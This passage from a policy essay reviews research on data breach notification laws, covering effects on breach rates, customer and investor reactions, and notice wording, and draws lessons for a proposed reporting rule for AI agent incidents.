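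Kim, Wang and Wu (2024), in *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification*, found the opposite. They used the same method but followed individual companies instead of adding up all breaches in a state. Companies suffered significantly fewer breaches once a law applied to them. Breaches that arose inside the company and attacks from outside both fell. The fall was larger at companies that relied more on sensitive customer data, held more digital and other intangible assets, or operated where privacy protection was stricter.

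Extra reporting cannot explain this result, because it would have raised the number of reported breaches. Some companies might have hidden breaches by looking for them less carefully or by deciding that they were unlikely to harm anyone, but the laws probably did not reduce disclosure overall, because most companies had no general duty to disclose before them.

The two studies may conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Vaaler and Greenwood's interval includes a fall of up to about 24 percent, so their result conflicts with that of Kim and colleagues only if the latter found a larger fall. The studies also seem to cover different organisations. Kim and colleagues examined executive appointments and weaknesses in internal controls, which listed companies have to publish, so their sample probably consists mainly of listed companies. The Clearinghouse database also includes government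 agencies and many small organisations. Perhaps large companies improved while town councils and small clinics did not. Vaaler and Greenwood could not have detected this by leaving out the largest companies, because they would have needed to study those companies separately.

The laws probably reduced breaches at some companies. The known distortion makes a fall harder to detect, but the study that followed individual companies still found one. The size of the fall is much less certain.

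Vaaler and Greenwood give two reasons why any effect of notification laws might be small. First, companies already had other reasons to avoid breaches. When hackers stole card details from the retailer Target in 2013, estimates of the cost to the company ranged from $248 million to $2.2 billion. A substantial share of this went to banks and payment networks, which probably did not learn of the breach any sooner because of notification laws. Second, the laws may have moved costs to customers, who responded to notices by paying for credit monitoring, and this would give companies less reason to prevent those losses.

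### New executives, cheaper capital and more cash

Kim and colleagues also looked at how the laws might have reduced breaches. Companies covered by a law were more likely to appoint executives who specialised in information technology and to repair weaknesses in their IT-related internal controls, such as checks that stop a former employee's account from opening the payroll system. Repairs improve security more directly than appointments, since a new executive may lack the budget or authority to change anything. Kim and colleagues present the appointments and repairs only as possible explanations for the fall in breaches.

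In *Can Shareholders Benefit from Consumer Protection Disclosure Mandates?*, Ashraf and Sunder (2023) also found that companies were more likely to increase their investment in cybersecurity and to have a cybersecurity officer after a state adopted a breach notification law. The companies' cost of equity, which is the return investors require for holding their shares, fell too. Investors require a higher return when they consider a company riskier. Ashraf and Sunder infer that the laws pushed managers to reduce the risk of a breach.

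A lower cost of equity is only indirect evidence of better security, because the prospect of more information about breaches may have reassured investors instead. But the cost fell less at companies that had already taken steps to manage cyber risk. We would expect this if investors were responding to better security, since these companies had less left to improve.

Boasiako and Keefe (2021), in *Data breaches and corporate liquidity management*, found that companies responded to notification laws in a different way, by holding more cash. They used 56,646 yearly observations of listed American companies outside finance and utilities from 1997 to 2015. After a state passed a law, companies increased their cash by 0.76 percent of total assets. A company with $100 million in assets, which would on average have held about $20 million in cash, therefore added about $760,000. The result held when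 they left out California, and it disappeared when they assigned the laws to states at random.

Boasiako and Keefe argue that breach notification laws made breaches more expensive for companies, which could no longer keep them secret. Insurance does not cover damage to a company's reputation, so companies saved more money in case of a breach. Most of the increase in savings came from companies that were small or young or paid no dividends, which tend to find it harder to raise money quickly.

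This seems to conflict with Ashraf and Sunder's finding that investors considered companies less risky after the laws. Both could be right if a law made each breach more expensive but led companies to have fewer of them. Companies may also have responded differently, with those that could afford prevention paying for it and the others saving money to cover the costs of a breach. Extra cash helps a company survive a breach but does not protect the customers whose data it loses.

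Boasiako and Keefe also examined companies that had disclosed a breach. These companies held more cash than comparable ones, by about 3 percent of total assets. They also raised less money from investors and lenders, and cut back on capital spending and acquisitions. A breach may therefore make a company less willing to invest just when it needs to repair its systems. But capital spending includes factories and vehicles as well as computers, so these figures do not show what happened to security budgets. The study also mainly compares different companies, and those that suffer breaches may have held more cash all along.

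None of these studies examined what a company said about its security. *Disclosure of Cybersecurity Investments and the Cost of Capital* comes closer, but it covers voluntary statements, not breach reports. It uses letters that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, sent to companies about their filings. Companies could borrow and raise equity more cheaply after disclosing their investments in security. This suggests that investors reward companies for describing their precautions, which lends some support to including remediation in a public report. The reward also gives companies a reason to exaggerate, so the description would need to be specific enough to check.

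### Exemptions and counts in a rule for AI agents

Companies responded to notification laws in several ways. The best-measured response, a ten-day improvement in web server software, was tiny, and it came from a law that required companies only to disclose breaches. The hospitals had a more specific incentive, an exemption from reporting, and they took the step it named. If a rule on AI agents exempts certain incidents from reporting, companies will probably adopt whatever safeguard the exemption names, and perhaps little else.

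If a rule exempted every incident in which a person had approved the agent's action, the wholesaler whose agent paid a fraudster could add an approval button and ask a clerk to press it 300 times a day. The clerk would soon stop reading the invoices, and the next fraudulent payment would go through without a report. A better rule would require the report anyway and have the operator state what the clerk saw, how long the clerk had to decide and how often the clerk had refused a payment. The case for requiring these details is only indirect, since it relies on one study of hospitals and on an analogy between encryption and human approval.

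The wholesaler lost its own $40,000, so it would have had a strong reason to fix the problem even without a reporting duty. Such a duty is likely to affect a company's behavior more when an agent harms outsiders, for example by sending a customer's medical history to the wrong address, because the company may bear little of the loss unless somebody finds out. A report should therefore state who suffered the loss and whether the company compensated them. No breach study has tested this item.

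Counts of agent incidents will have the same problem as breach counts. The number of reports will probably jump in the first year of mandatory reporting, whether or not agents have become more dangerous, and it will rise again as more companies use them. Three further details would make the numbers easier to interpret: the date of the incident, how the company discovered it, and how many similar tasks the agent carried out over the same period. Three bad payments out of 200 suggest a very different problem from three out of 200,000. A rise in incidents may even be good news if companies found them through their own monitoring, but not if customers had to point them out. The value of these details is also untested, but without them researchers would find the new rule as hard to judge as Vaaler and Greenwood found the old ones.

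## How customers and investors responded to disclosed breaches

Hydari and colleagues tested whether companies are right to fear losing customers after a breach. They studied Home Depot, the largest home improvement retailer in the United States.

### The Home Depot breach

In 2014 hackers used a supplier's stolen login to get into Home Depot's network. They installed malware on the tills and took about 56 million card numbers over several months, more than anyone had stolen from a retailer before. Hydari and colleagues obtained records of the debit card payments that one large bank had processed at 302 Home Depot stores during the 20 weeks from late June to mid-November.

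The breach affected every Home Depot store, so the team compared 188 stores that had a Lowe's within three miles with 114 that did not. Angry customers near a Lowe's could easily shop elsewhere, while most customers of the other stores would have to keep coming. Comparing sales before and after the news would have mixed up the effect of the breach with the usual change between summer and autumn. Comparing Home Depot with Lowe's, its main rival, would have exaggerated any loss, because customers who left one would probably go to the other.

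The team detected no difference. The estimated effect on the logarithm of sales was 0.00, with a standard error of 0.09, so the 95 percent confidence interval is

0.00 ± 1.96 × 0.09 = −0.18 to +0.18

That corresponds to anything from a fall of 16 percent to a rise of 19 percent. The estimate for the number of visits, 0.01 with a standard error of 0.03, is more informative because it makes a fall of more than about 5 percent unlikely. But 5 percent of Home Depot's annual revenue would have been about $4 billion, so even this estimate does not rule out a large loss.

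The design also misses any loss that all the stores shared. If the stores near a Lowe's lost 12 percent of their sales and the others lost 10 percent, the estimated loss would be 2 percentage points. Some customers far from a Lowe's may have put off buying a new kitchen, or driven more than three miles to buy one.

Brian Krebs, an independent journalist, broke the news of the Home Depot breach on 2 September, and the company seems not to have known about it until then. The study therefore measures the effect of bad publicity and provides little evidence of what notification laws add. Card breaches may also give customers unusually little reason to leave. As Hydari and colleagues point out, American law requires the card issuer to prove that a disputed credit card charge was authorised, so banks bear much of the cost of fraud.

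One breach and an imprecise estimate are too little evidence for Hydari and colleagues' conclusion that notification laws may be ineffective. Their argument about why customers might stay is more persuasive. A shopper who hears about a breach still doesn't know whether a competing store is any safer, and the news may barely change the shopper's estimate of the risk of another breach.

### Customers who did react

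*The effect of a data breach announcement on customer behavior* (Janakiraman, Lim and Rishika, 2018) examined a retailer that had suffered a breach in one of its several sales channels, comparing customers whose data had leaked with customers whose data had not. Those whose data had leaked cut their spending significantly, but they also moved to the retailer's other channels, so the retailer kept some of the business that the breached channel lost. Its most regular customers reacted least. According to Hydari and colleagues, the effect on spending also wore off over time.

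Molitor, in *Customer Responses and Economic Consequences of Data Breach Announcements*, found a similarly brief effect at a hospitality company after a breach exposed more than 380 million customer records. The company's revenue fell for about two months and then recovered. The Home Depot data covered eleven weeks after the news, so they could have shown a two-month fall if it was larger at stores near a Lowe's than at other stores.

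Some customers keep buying but change how they pay. *Transient Customer Response to Data Breaches of Their Information* found that digital payments fell by 9 percent relative to cash immediately after a breach at an Indian food delivery platform. Three months later the drop had disappeared. Few customers left the platform, and breaches at a bank and an online grocer had even weaker effects.

*Cash Substitution and Deferred Consumption as Data-Breach Harms* (Liu and Strahilevitz, 2025) found that people in the United States also switched from credit cards to cash, and temporarily bought less, when they learned of a local breach. Customers who switched gave up cash-back rewards and the short-term loan that comes with a credit card. These findings may matter more for lawsuits than for retailers. Federal judges have dismissed many breach lawsuits because the victims could not show a concrete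 injury, and Liu and Strahilevitz argue that these small losses would count as one.

### Patients and hospitals

Medical records are more sensitive than card numbers, and patients can't get a refund from a bank when their records are exposed. But patients often have little choice of hospital, because their insurance may cover only one nearby.

Kwon and Johnson (2015), in *The Market Effect of Healthcare Security*, compared changes in patient numbers at 761 hospitals, matching those that had suffered a breach with similar ones that had not. They found no effect within a year. Over three years, hospitals with more breaches lost outpatients and admissions, but the loss was significant only among hospitals that faced real local competition.

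The size of the three-year effect is hard to believe. Taken literally, the coefficient for admissions means each breach in the previous three years cut a hospital's admissions by about 46 percent, or 63 percent for hospitals in competitive markets. Hospitals that suffer several breaches may be badly run in other ways, and patients may have left for those reasons.

The same researchers later reached a much smaller estimate. *Unraveling the Impact of Data Breaches* (Kwon and Johnson, 2025) compared 883 breached hospitals with 883 others from 2010 to 2017 and found that a breach reduced admissions by 2.1 percent. This figure is more plausible. It is still uncertain because the paper also found that a breach affected other hospitals in the same area. If a patient leaves the breached hospital for its neighbour, one hospital loses an admission and the other gains one, so a comparison between the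 two counts the move twice.

Location data also suggest that some patients switch providers after a breach, according to Public Citizen's *Study finds consumer medical data breaches can cause consumers to switch providers*. Few patients change hospitals, though.

### Share prices

Investors can punish a company even if its customers don't. To measure this, researchers use an event study, which compares a share's return on the day of the news with the return it would normally have had, given what the whole market did that day. The difference is called the abnormal return:

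abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α is the share's usual daily return when the market does not move, and β is how strongly the share follows the market. Researchers estimate both from the months before the news. If α is 0 and β is 1, and the share rises by 0.1 percent on a day when the market rises by 0.5 percent, the abnormal return is −0.4 percent.

In *Is There a Cost to Privacy Breaches?* (2006), Acquisti, Friedman and Telang applied this method to 79 breaches at listed companies between 2000 and early 2006. Shares fell an average of 0.41 percent on the day of the announcement and 0.58 percent over two days. From the third day the cumulative fall was no longer statistically significant, and after ten days the average was a gain of 1.3 percent, also not significant. The median first-day fall was smaller than the average, at 0.22 percent, and about four in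 ten companies had no abnormal fall.

The averages conceal large differences between breaches, some of which the table shows.

| Type of breach | Number of breaches | Average abnormal return on the day |
|---|---:|---:|
| At a retailer | 14 | −1.57% |
| At a financial company | 26 | +0.05% |
| Fewer than 100,000 people affected | 31 | +0.20% |
| 100,000 to 500,000 people affected | 22 | −0.46% |
| More than 500,000 people affected | 9 | −2.66% |
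| Evidence of a deliberate attack | 33 | −0.87% |
| No evidence of a deliberate attack | 41 | −0.10% |
| Another company responsible | 17 | +0.16% |

Acquisti and colleagues suggest that retailers suffered more because their customers can switch more easily than a bank's. The last row may mean that investors forgive a company that can blame a contractor, which would give the operator of an AI agent a reason to blame the developer. But these groups are small and overlap. When the team analysed the features together, neither a company's industry nor another company's responsibility for the breach made a significant difference. Breaches affecting more than 100,000 people still reduced returns by 1.2 percentage points, a marginally significant result.

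Larger companies had smaller percentage losses. The average percentage loss would imply an average loss of more than $140 million, but averaging each company's dollar loss gave only about $10 million.

Other researchers have found larger falls. Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan (2004) put the loss from internet security breaches at 2.1 percent of market value within two days. *Hacking Corporate Reputations* (Akey, Lewellen and colleagues, 2024) studied 287 data breaches from 1999 to 2015 and found a fall of 1 to 1.5 percent. It also found that breached companies had lower valuations, relative to the book value of their assets, for up to five years. This is consistent with the quick recovery in the earlier study, because share prices vary so much over ten days that a lasting loss of 1 percent would be very hard to see.

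It's unclear how much of these losses comes from customers, because investors also expect fines, lawsuits and repair bills. ChoicePoint, a company that sold consumer data, let criminals obtain more than 163,000 credit reports. Its shares fell from $46.01 to $37.64 within weeks but had recovered a year later. The company paid $15 million in penalties, about a tenth of its earnings for 2005.

Bohn (2025), in *Study on the Impact of Data Breaches on Firm Value*, found that companies lost less value after a breach if they disclosed their security risks in more detail. The detail may reassure investors, or well-run companies may both disclose more and recover faster. Either way, the finding is mild evidence against the fear that a fuller report must cost a company more.

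### Damage to reputation, and how companies repair it

In *Do data breaches damage reputation?* (2021), Makridis studied 45 companies between 2002 and 2018 and found that only the largest and most prominent breaches reduced a company's reputational capital, an estimate of what its reputation is worth. It fell by 5 to 9 percent after those breaches and rose by 26 to 29 percent after an average breach.

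A memo by the think tank FDD (2020) attributes such gains to media exposure, which makes a company more familiar. Exposure may help a little, but losing customers' data is unlikely to make a reputation a quarter more valuable. Companies that were already growing may have attracted more hackers. The result for the largest breaches is more believable and agrees with the share price evidence.

Akey and colleagues found more general damage. After a breach, brands were weaker in consumer surveys and local news coverage became more negative. They also found that companies lost more of their existing customers after a scandal, but the scandals in that analysis were events such as pollution and discrimination, not data breaches.

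Breached companies then spent money to recover. They gave between $700,000 and $1.49 million more a year to charity over the next four years, and were 12 percentage points more likely to discuss IT security in their annual reports. They raised wages only if the breach had exposed employees' records, which suggests they directed their spending toward the people affected by the breach.

Publicity about a breach pushes a company to look better, which it can do without fixing the fault. It might donate to the local opera, for example, which would not help the people whose data leaked. This is a reason to require public reports on AI agent incidents to describe remediation, so that readers can see whether the company repaired anything. Nobody has tested whether such a requirement would shift spending from charity to repairs.

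### What people say and what they do

Surveys suggest a much stronger reaction than sales figures do. The Ponemon Institute, a research company that Kwon and Johnson cite, found in 2012 that 57 percent of respondents would want to find another healthcare provider if theirs lost their medical records. Kwon and Johnson later measured a 2.1 percent fall in admissions. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because many people who want to leave a hospital don't need one that year. But in a later Ponemon survey, 71 percent said they rarely left a provider after a breach. As reasons, 67 percent said it was too hard to find another with comparable services, and 61 percent said they thought breaches were unavoidable.

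People who have received a notice give a more useful answer. RAND's *Consumer Attitudes Toward Data Breach Notifications and Loss of Personal Information* found that only 11 percent of respondents had stopped dealing with the company after a breach. RAND, a research organisation, surveyed 2,038 American adults in May and June 2015, according to the legal news site JD Supra. The 11 percent figure relies on people's memories, and some may have left for other reasons. Of those who had received a notice, 44 percent already knew about the breach.

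Customers can also lose trust in a company without leaving it. *Reactions by Actual Data Breach Victims over Time* (Schlackl, Pethig and colleagues, 2026) studied Facebook users after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a quiz app had harvested the data of 87 million people for a political consulting company. In April 2018 Facebook told each user whether the app had taken their data. The researchers had surveyed 380 users just before this, when all of them knew about the scandal but not whether it affected them, and did so again about two weeks later.

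Compared with the other users, the 104 victims lost 0.23 points of trust on a seven-point scale, and their intention to keep using Facebook fell by 0.24 points. This second effect disappeared when the team excluded people who had logged into the app themselves. The two groups differed most in the feeling that Facebook had broken its obligations to them, which hardly changed among the victims but faded among the other users. Being told seems to have kept this feeling from fading among the victims too.

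Six months later, the differences between the two groups had disappeared. The comparison included only 183 people, 52 of them victims, so it could have missed a small difference. It also doesn't show that trust had returned to its pre-scandal level, because the first survey took place three weeks after the news broke.

The team then ran an experiment with 653 people and an imaginary social network. Victims who would have found it hard to leave came to judge the network more favourably, apparently to ease the discomfort of staying with a company they disapproved of. If the same happens with AI agents, a business that has built its invoicing around one agent may talk itself into trusting that agent again, and its continued use of the agent will be weak evidence that the agent is safe.

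Facebook's shares fell by 7 percent the day after news of the scandal, and the FTC later fined the company $5 billion.

### Explanations, apologies and compensation

People who have received breach notices care more about prevention than about apologies. In RAND's survey summary, *One-Fourth of American Adults Notified of Data Breach in Past Year* (2016), most respondents said they would be highly satisfied if the company took measures to prevent a similar breach, offered free credit monitoring or notified them immediately. They valued each of these more than an apology or compensation for financial loss.

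Researchers have also tested companies' responses by asking people to imagine a breach. Choi, Kim and Jiang (2016), in *Influence of Firm's Recovery Endeavors upon Privacy Breach on Online Customer Behavior*, for example, put a hypothetical case to 1,007 online customers to study how a company's efforts to make amends affect what customers do. In experiments of this kind, corrective action and compensation have generally done more than an apology to keep customers. In another, with nearly 1,000 adults, Nikkhah and Grover found that customers expect prompt disclosure and want to hear it from the company itself, according to the University of Arkansas' *After a Data Breach, How Should Companies Respond?*

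These results probably exaggerate how much the wording matters. Schlackl and colleagues found weaker reactions among real victims than earlier researchers had found with imaginary breaches. Someone who reads a scenario has to think about the company's response, while a real customer may throw the letter away. Hydari and colleagues also describe a study by Gwebu, Wang and Wang (2018), who found that the response mattered less for companies that already had a good reputation, and that only a few kinds of response helped other companies.

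The results suggest that customers want to hear about remediation, which gives some support for including it in an AI agent incident report. But participants in the experiments had no way to check a company's claim that it had fixed the problem, and no reason to doubt it, so the results can't show whether a verifiable commitment works better than a vague promise. A company that cares only about keeping its customers may find that a vague promise is enough.

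### Which companies feel the pressure

For most companies, the cost of publicity alone is probably small. Suppose a retailer with annual sales of $100 million loses 2.1 percent of its sales, matching the drop in hospital admissions, for two months, the duration in the hospitality breach. It would lose $350,000 in sales, or $70,000 in profit if it makes 20 cents on each dollar. *Understanding the Relationship Between Data Breaches and Hospital Advertising Expenditures* cites Romanosky's estimate that the median cost of a breach to American companies is $200,000. That figure includes the investigation, notices, credit monitoring, lawsuits and fines. My example mixes figures from different industries, but it suggests that a typical company may lose more to legal fees and notices than to departing customers.

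The pressure is probably greater on companies that sell to the public, have close competitors and suffer a very large breach. The evidence for each condition is suggestive at best, and Home Depot met all three and had no detectable loss of customers.

The wholesaler whose agent paid a fraudster meets none of these conditions. It sells to other businesses, only one supplier was affected, and few of its customers would hear of the incident. A developer that sells an agent directly to the public has more to fear, especially if its users can cancel a monthly subscription and switch to a rival.

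Many AI agents run inside products that carry another company's name, which partly shields their developers from consumers. Acquisti and colleagues point out that companies that handle data for others are shielded in the same way. A public report should therefore name the developer as well as the operator, and state how many people the incident harmed. The case for including both items rests only on pressure from customers and investors, and that pressure is weak. Businesses that buy agents may make better use of such reports than the public, since they choose between developers and can ask for changes before they renew a contract.

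## What breach notices say and what readers do with them

Customers can respond only to what a company tells them, and most of the early notification laws let the company decide what to say. Bisogni's *Proving Limits of State Data Breach Notification Laws* (2016) found that 32 of the 47 state laws in 2014 set no requirements for the content of a notice. Among the other 15 laws, 13 required companies to name the type of data, 12 to give their name and contact details, and nine to describe in general terms what had happened. Only four required the date of the breach, and only four required general advice on what to do. North Carolina's law required eight of the 11 elements Bisogni listed, while New York's required two.

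In 2015 President Obama proposed a federal law that would have replaced all of these, but Congress never passed it. It would have required companies to list the types of data exposed and give contact details for themselves and the credit agencies, but not to give the date or describe what happened.

California has since prescribed the title and headings of a notice, and *You ‘Might’ Be Affected* (Zou, Danino and colleagues, 2019) lists six other states that offer companies a looser template. The European Union requires a plain description of the breach and advice on protective measures. James Lee, president of the Identity Theft Resource Center (ITRC), a nonprofit that helps victims, thinks most American states still require too little. He told SC Media that even states with strong laws often fail to enforce them.

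### What companies wrote in 2014

Bisogni studied 445 letters that companies sent to customers in 2014. He downloaded them from the attorneys general of California, Maryland, New Hampshire and Vermont, the only states that published such letters at the time. Those four states had about 15 percent of the country's residents, yet the letters covered 57 percent of the 783 breaches publicly known that year. Bisogni takes this as a sign that many breaches elsewhere never became public. National companies account for part of the gap, since a breach that affected just one customer in Vermont could enter his sample.

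Bisogni called a letter's description of the event transparent if it covered at least two of three things: the type of event, its cause and the company's response. By that lenient standard, 92 percent of the letters passed. But no company told its customers how many records it had lost. Companies often gave that number to the attorney general at about the same time, and Bisogni concludes that they kept it from customers on purpose.

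### The date of the breach and the date of discovery

A customer who knows when a breach began knows how far back to check her bank statements and how long a thief may have had her data. The date of discovery lets her judge how quickly the company told her. The time between the two dates is how long the company took to notice the breach, a rough measure of how well it monitors its systems.

Only 166 of the 445 letters gave both dates, and 70 gave neither. Bisogni calculated three intervals from the letters that gave the necessary dates, leaving out a few extreme cases.

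| Interval | Letters | Average (days) |
|---|---:|---:|
| From breach to discovery | 163 | 113.1 |
| From discovery to notice | 266 | 38.0 |
| From breach to notice | 265 | 132.9 |

The first two averages do not add up to the third because they come from different sets of letters. The median time from breach to notice was only 58 days, so a minority of very late letters pulled up the average.

The delay before discovery depended on the type of breach. Companies noticed a lost or stolen laptop or file after 18 days on average, but they took 158 days to notice a hack and 250 to notice a theft by an insider (the last figure comes from only 12 letters). If a company had written to its customers on the day it discovered a hack, they would still have heard about five months after the breach, on average. A legal deadline that runs from discovery, like California's new one, cannot shorten the delay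 before discovery.

These averages may be too low, because a company that took a year to act has a reason to leave out the dates. For 2020 to 2025, Privacy Rights Clearinghouse put the median time from breach to notice in California at 136 days, more than twice Bisogni's figure. The samples differ, so it is hard to say how much slower companies became. The Clearinghouse still could find no breach date for 46 percent of the breaches reported in 2025.

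An AI agent incident report should include both dates for the same reasons. The wholesaler's agent paid a fraudster three days before anyone noticed, and the wholesaler's other suppliers would want to know whether the agent changed their bank details during those three days. Bisogni did not measure what readers did with the dates, so this recommendation rests only on an argument about their usefulness.

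### How companies played down the risk

Bisogni judged 30 percent of the letters to be reassuring in tone, 60 percent neutral and 10 percent alarming. The company urged customers to do something in just under half of the letters and only listed options in the rest. The insurer Allianz, for example, told customers that they might wish to check their accounts "for your own peace of mind". Liberty Tax, a tax preparation company, began with its commitment to confidentiality and a summary of Maryland's notification law before mentioning that someone might have filed tax returns in customers' names.

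Bisogni classed 103 letters, or 23 percent, as belittling the event. These letters reassured readers or described the event without dates, and recommended no particular action.

Bisogni also found that companies took a reassuring tone in 45 percent of letters about data that staff had posted online or sent to the wrong person, but in only 18 percent of letters about hacks. He suspects that companies minimise a breach when it is their own fault. A better explanation may be that a misdirected email is usually less dangerous than a deliberate theft. Companies were reassuring in only 22 percent of letters about thefts by insiders, even though Bisogni holds them largely responsible for those breaches too.

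*An investigation of the impact of data breach severity on the readability* provides better evidence of evasion. It covers 512 breaches at 281 American companies from 2012 to 2015. Letters about more severe breaches were longer, harder to read, and contained fewer numbers. A serious breach may need a longer explanation, but the company should also have more numbers to report.

Zou and colleagues found that companies often blurred the risk with words such as "may" and "potentially". Many also reassured readers that they had found no evidence of misuse. But a company usually cannot see what a thief does with a stolen Social Security number, so it would often lack such evidence even if the thief had used it. The HIPAA Journal's *U.S. Data Compromises Hit Record Breaches in 2025* describes how a healthcare provider might tell patients that their data was "potentially subject to unauthorized access"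 when criminals have already posted it online for anyone to download.

Sometimes the company does not know whether anyone took the data. One letter in Bisogni's study came from an Ameriprise financial adviser, after someone broke into the adviser's office and set it on fire. The adviser wrote that it was unclear whether anyone had taken the client's information, and listed what the file would have contained. This is more useful than saying only that data "may" have been taken, because the client can see why there is doubt and prepare in case everything in the file was taken.

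### The disappearing cause

Companies have become much less willing to explain how a breach happened. The Identity Theft Resource Center's *2024 Data Breach Report* (2025) gives yearly figures for notices that omit the "attack vector", the kind of method that exposed the data, such as phishing, ransomware or a stolen device. The centre published later figures in its *2025 Annual Data Breach Report* (2026) and *Malicious Insiders Surge as H1 2026 Data Compromises Set Pace* (2026).

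| Year | Notices that omitted the attack vector |
|---|---:|
| 2019 | 0% |
| 2020 | 0% |
| 2021 | 7% |
| 2022 | 40% |
| 2023 | 45% |
| 2024 | 65% |
| 2025 | 70% |
| 2026 (first half) | 76% |

The zeros are rounded, since the ITRC found two such notices in each of those years. Such a steep change after near-perfect disclosure suggests that the centre may have begun to classify notices more strictly, although Lee describes the change as real. The recent figures are easier to trust because Privacy Rights Clearinghouse found something similar. It had access to letters for 1,647 of the breaches reported in 2025. The company named a specific method of attack in only 17 percent of these cases and mentioned "suspicious activity" in 80 percent.

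A company can name the attack vector without giving the root cause. If it reports only "phishing", readers learn that an employee fell for a fake email, but not why one employee's password was enough to open the whole customer database.

Lee said in IT Brew's *ITRC breach report reveals lack of detailed breach reporting* (2026) that before 2020, a business or a person could usually learn from a notice how to avoid a similar breach elsewhere. The ITRC wants lawmakers to require companies to disclose the exact cause of a breach. Companies have legal reasons to withhold the cause, including Massachusetts's ban on telling residents what it was.

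A company may also tell the state more than the public sees. More than half of the 2025 filings in the Clearinghouse's database came from Massachusetts, Texas, Indiana and Oregon, which publish summary tables instead of the letters. A rule requiring AI companies to report the cause of an incident will therefore do little to help other companies unless the agency that receives the reports publishes the cause or passes it on.

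### Long letters with buried advice

Zou and colleagues examined 161 notices from Maryland's public database, chosen at random from 326 that companies sent in the first half of 2018. Nearly all were mailed letters. The median notice required about a tenth-grade reading level, and the hardest required a university level.

Most companies explained what customers could do, often in detail, but they buried the advice in long paragraphs and gave little indication of which step mattered most or how soon to take it. A reader could conclude that a credit freeze and a free credit report give similar protection, though the freeze gives far more.

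Maryland's law may have contributed to the clutter by requiring companies to include contact details for the credit agencies, the FTC and the attorney general. Readers can't tell from a list of addresses what to do first. Similarly, a long mandatory form for AI agent incidents could produce a complete report that an affected person cannot use. Help Net Security's *How to write an effective data breach notification?* summarises the team's advice to companies, which includes using headings and lists and highlighting the key information.

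### How many people protect themselves

Recipients are much more likely to accept help that a company has arranged than to take stronger measures themselves. Zou and colleagues cite RAND's survey, in which 62 percent of respondents said they had accepted an offer of free credit monitoring. They also cite a 2014 Ponemon Institute survey in which 32 percent said they ignored breach notices. After the credit agency Equifax lost the records of almost half the US population in 2017, fewer than 1 percent of people froze their credit within ten days.

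These figures measure different things, and some people may have frozen their credit later. But credit monitoring, the most popular response, is one of the weaker ones because it only alerts people to suspicious activity.

The ITRC asked 1,040 consumers about breach notices for its 2025 report, and 80 percent had received at least one in the previous year. Those who did nothing afterwards gave several reasons, according to The HIPAA Journal:

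- 48 percent were tired of receiving so many notices.
- 46 percent felt helpless.
- 42 percent thought from the wording that the breach was not serious.
- 36 percent distrusted the notice and thought it was a scam.

The third answer is weak evidence that the reassuring tone Bisogni found discourages people from acting, because people don't always know why they didn't act, and some of those breaches probably were not serious.

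Many people never learn of a breach. Mayer, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Now I'm a bit angry*, checked the email addresses of 413 people against Have I Been Pwned, a public database of breaches. They showed each participant up to three breaches that had exposed that participant's data. This avoids the main weakness of surveys that ask people to remember past breaches or imagine new ones.

Seventy-three percent of the participants had been affected by at least one breach, but they had not known about 74 percent of the breaches they saw. Some companies may never have sent notices, so the participants had not necessarily thrown them away. Participants were mostly not very worried. Fifty-six percent of their ratings were "slightly" or "somewhat" concerned, and 19 percent were not concerned at all. Only 14 percent of participants correctly blamed the hackers or the breached company. Others blamed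 their own habits or thought breaches were inevitable.

Participants said they had changed their passwords, or were very likely to, in response to more than half of the breaches, and gave similar answers about checking their credit reports and bank statements. They were more likely to act if they were more concerned or already knew about the breach. Mayer and colleagues therefore suggest that better communication could lead more people to protect themselves, but people who follow security news may be more careful anyway.

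*Awareness, Intention, (In)Action* (2023) followed up with 108 of the participants about six months later. Many had not done what they intended. Some had forgotten, while others no longer cared, thought it was too much trouble or had given up on protecting their data. Participants were most likely to have changed passwords or checked their accounts, and least likely to have taken legal action or complained to a consumer agency. A reporting system that relies on injured people to complain would therefore miss many incidents.

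### Tests of what a notice contains

Few researchers have varied the content of a notice and measured what readers did next. Zou and colleagues describe three studies that come close. Golla and colleagues examined how people reacted to real notices about leaked passwords. Most of the notices worried participants but did not make them plan to change the password. This is discouraging, because passwords are the one case in which Verstraete and Zarsky expected notices to work well.

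More encouragingly, Mikhed and Vogan found that people were more likely to sign up for fraud protection when they had clear evidence that a breach had affected them. A company that knows whose data leaked should therefore tell those people plainly, and one that doesn't know should explain why.

Jenkins and colleagues found that fewer than 30 percent of the notices they analysed used visual elements such as bold type or underlined subject lines. In a follow-up experiment, these elements helped restore the company's reputation. That gives companies a reason to format notices well, but it doesn't show that readers protected themselves any better.

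The fall in medical identity theft after California standardised its notices is the only evidence that links the format of a notice to less harm. No experiment seems to have tested whether people act more often when a company gives them one urgent instruction instead of ten suggestions. Such an experiment would be cheap, since a company that has to send 50,000 letters could randomly assign people one of two versions and count how many recipients of each sign up for protection.

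### What an affected person can use

Affected people most need to know which of their data leaked, because they cannot otherwise choose between changing a password, replacing a bank card and freezing their credit. They also need the date of the breach and one or two recommended steps in order of urgency. If they have never heard of the company, the notice should explain how the company got their data. The breach at 700Credit, which runs credit checks for car dealerships, exposed the data of 5.8 million people in 2025. Someone who had dealt only with the dealership could easily mistake a letter from 700Credit for a scam.

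The only support for these items is that they can help people protect themselves, and that support is fairly weak because few people take the stronger measures. A company can help more reliably by acting for its customers where possible, for example by resetting leaked passwords itself.

The technical cause of a breach helps an affected person only if it changes what she should do. If thieves got into her account by trying a password stolen from another website, she should stop reusing it. If they exploited a flaw in the company's software, she can do little with that information, but other companies that use the software can act on it. In 2023, a flaw in the file transfer program MOVEit led to more than 1,000 separate breach notifications, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse.

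The number of victims also matters mainly to regulators and journalists, who need it to decide which incidents deserve their attention. Bisogni wants companies to include it in letters so that customers can judge the size of a breach, but a stolen Social Security number is dangerous to its owner even in a small breach.

Readers may not be able to learn how many people a breach affected from one company alone. PowerSchool, which provides student record systems to thousands of school districts, suffered a breach in December 2024. News reports put the number of students affected as high as 62 million, but the Clearinghouse could confirm fewer than 900,000 people from state filings. Many districts kept their records on their own computers, and PowerSchool left those districts out of its notice because it could not see their records. The developer of an AI agent may likewise be unable to count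 the people harmed by agents that operators run on their own systems. An incident report should therefore include the operator's count of the people affected and the developer's list of other operators using the same version of the agent, though neither item has been tested.

Suppose a clinic's AI agent emails a patient's medical history to a stranger. The patient needs to know what the agent sent, when, to whom, and whether the recipient has deleted it. She does not need to know which permission setting let the agent send email outside the clinic, but other clinics that use the same agent need to know this before their own agents make the same mistake.

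## How AI agent incidents have been disclosed so far

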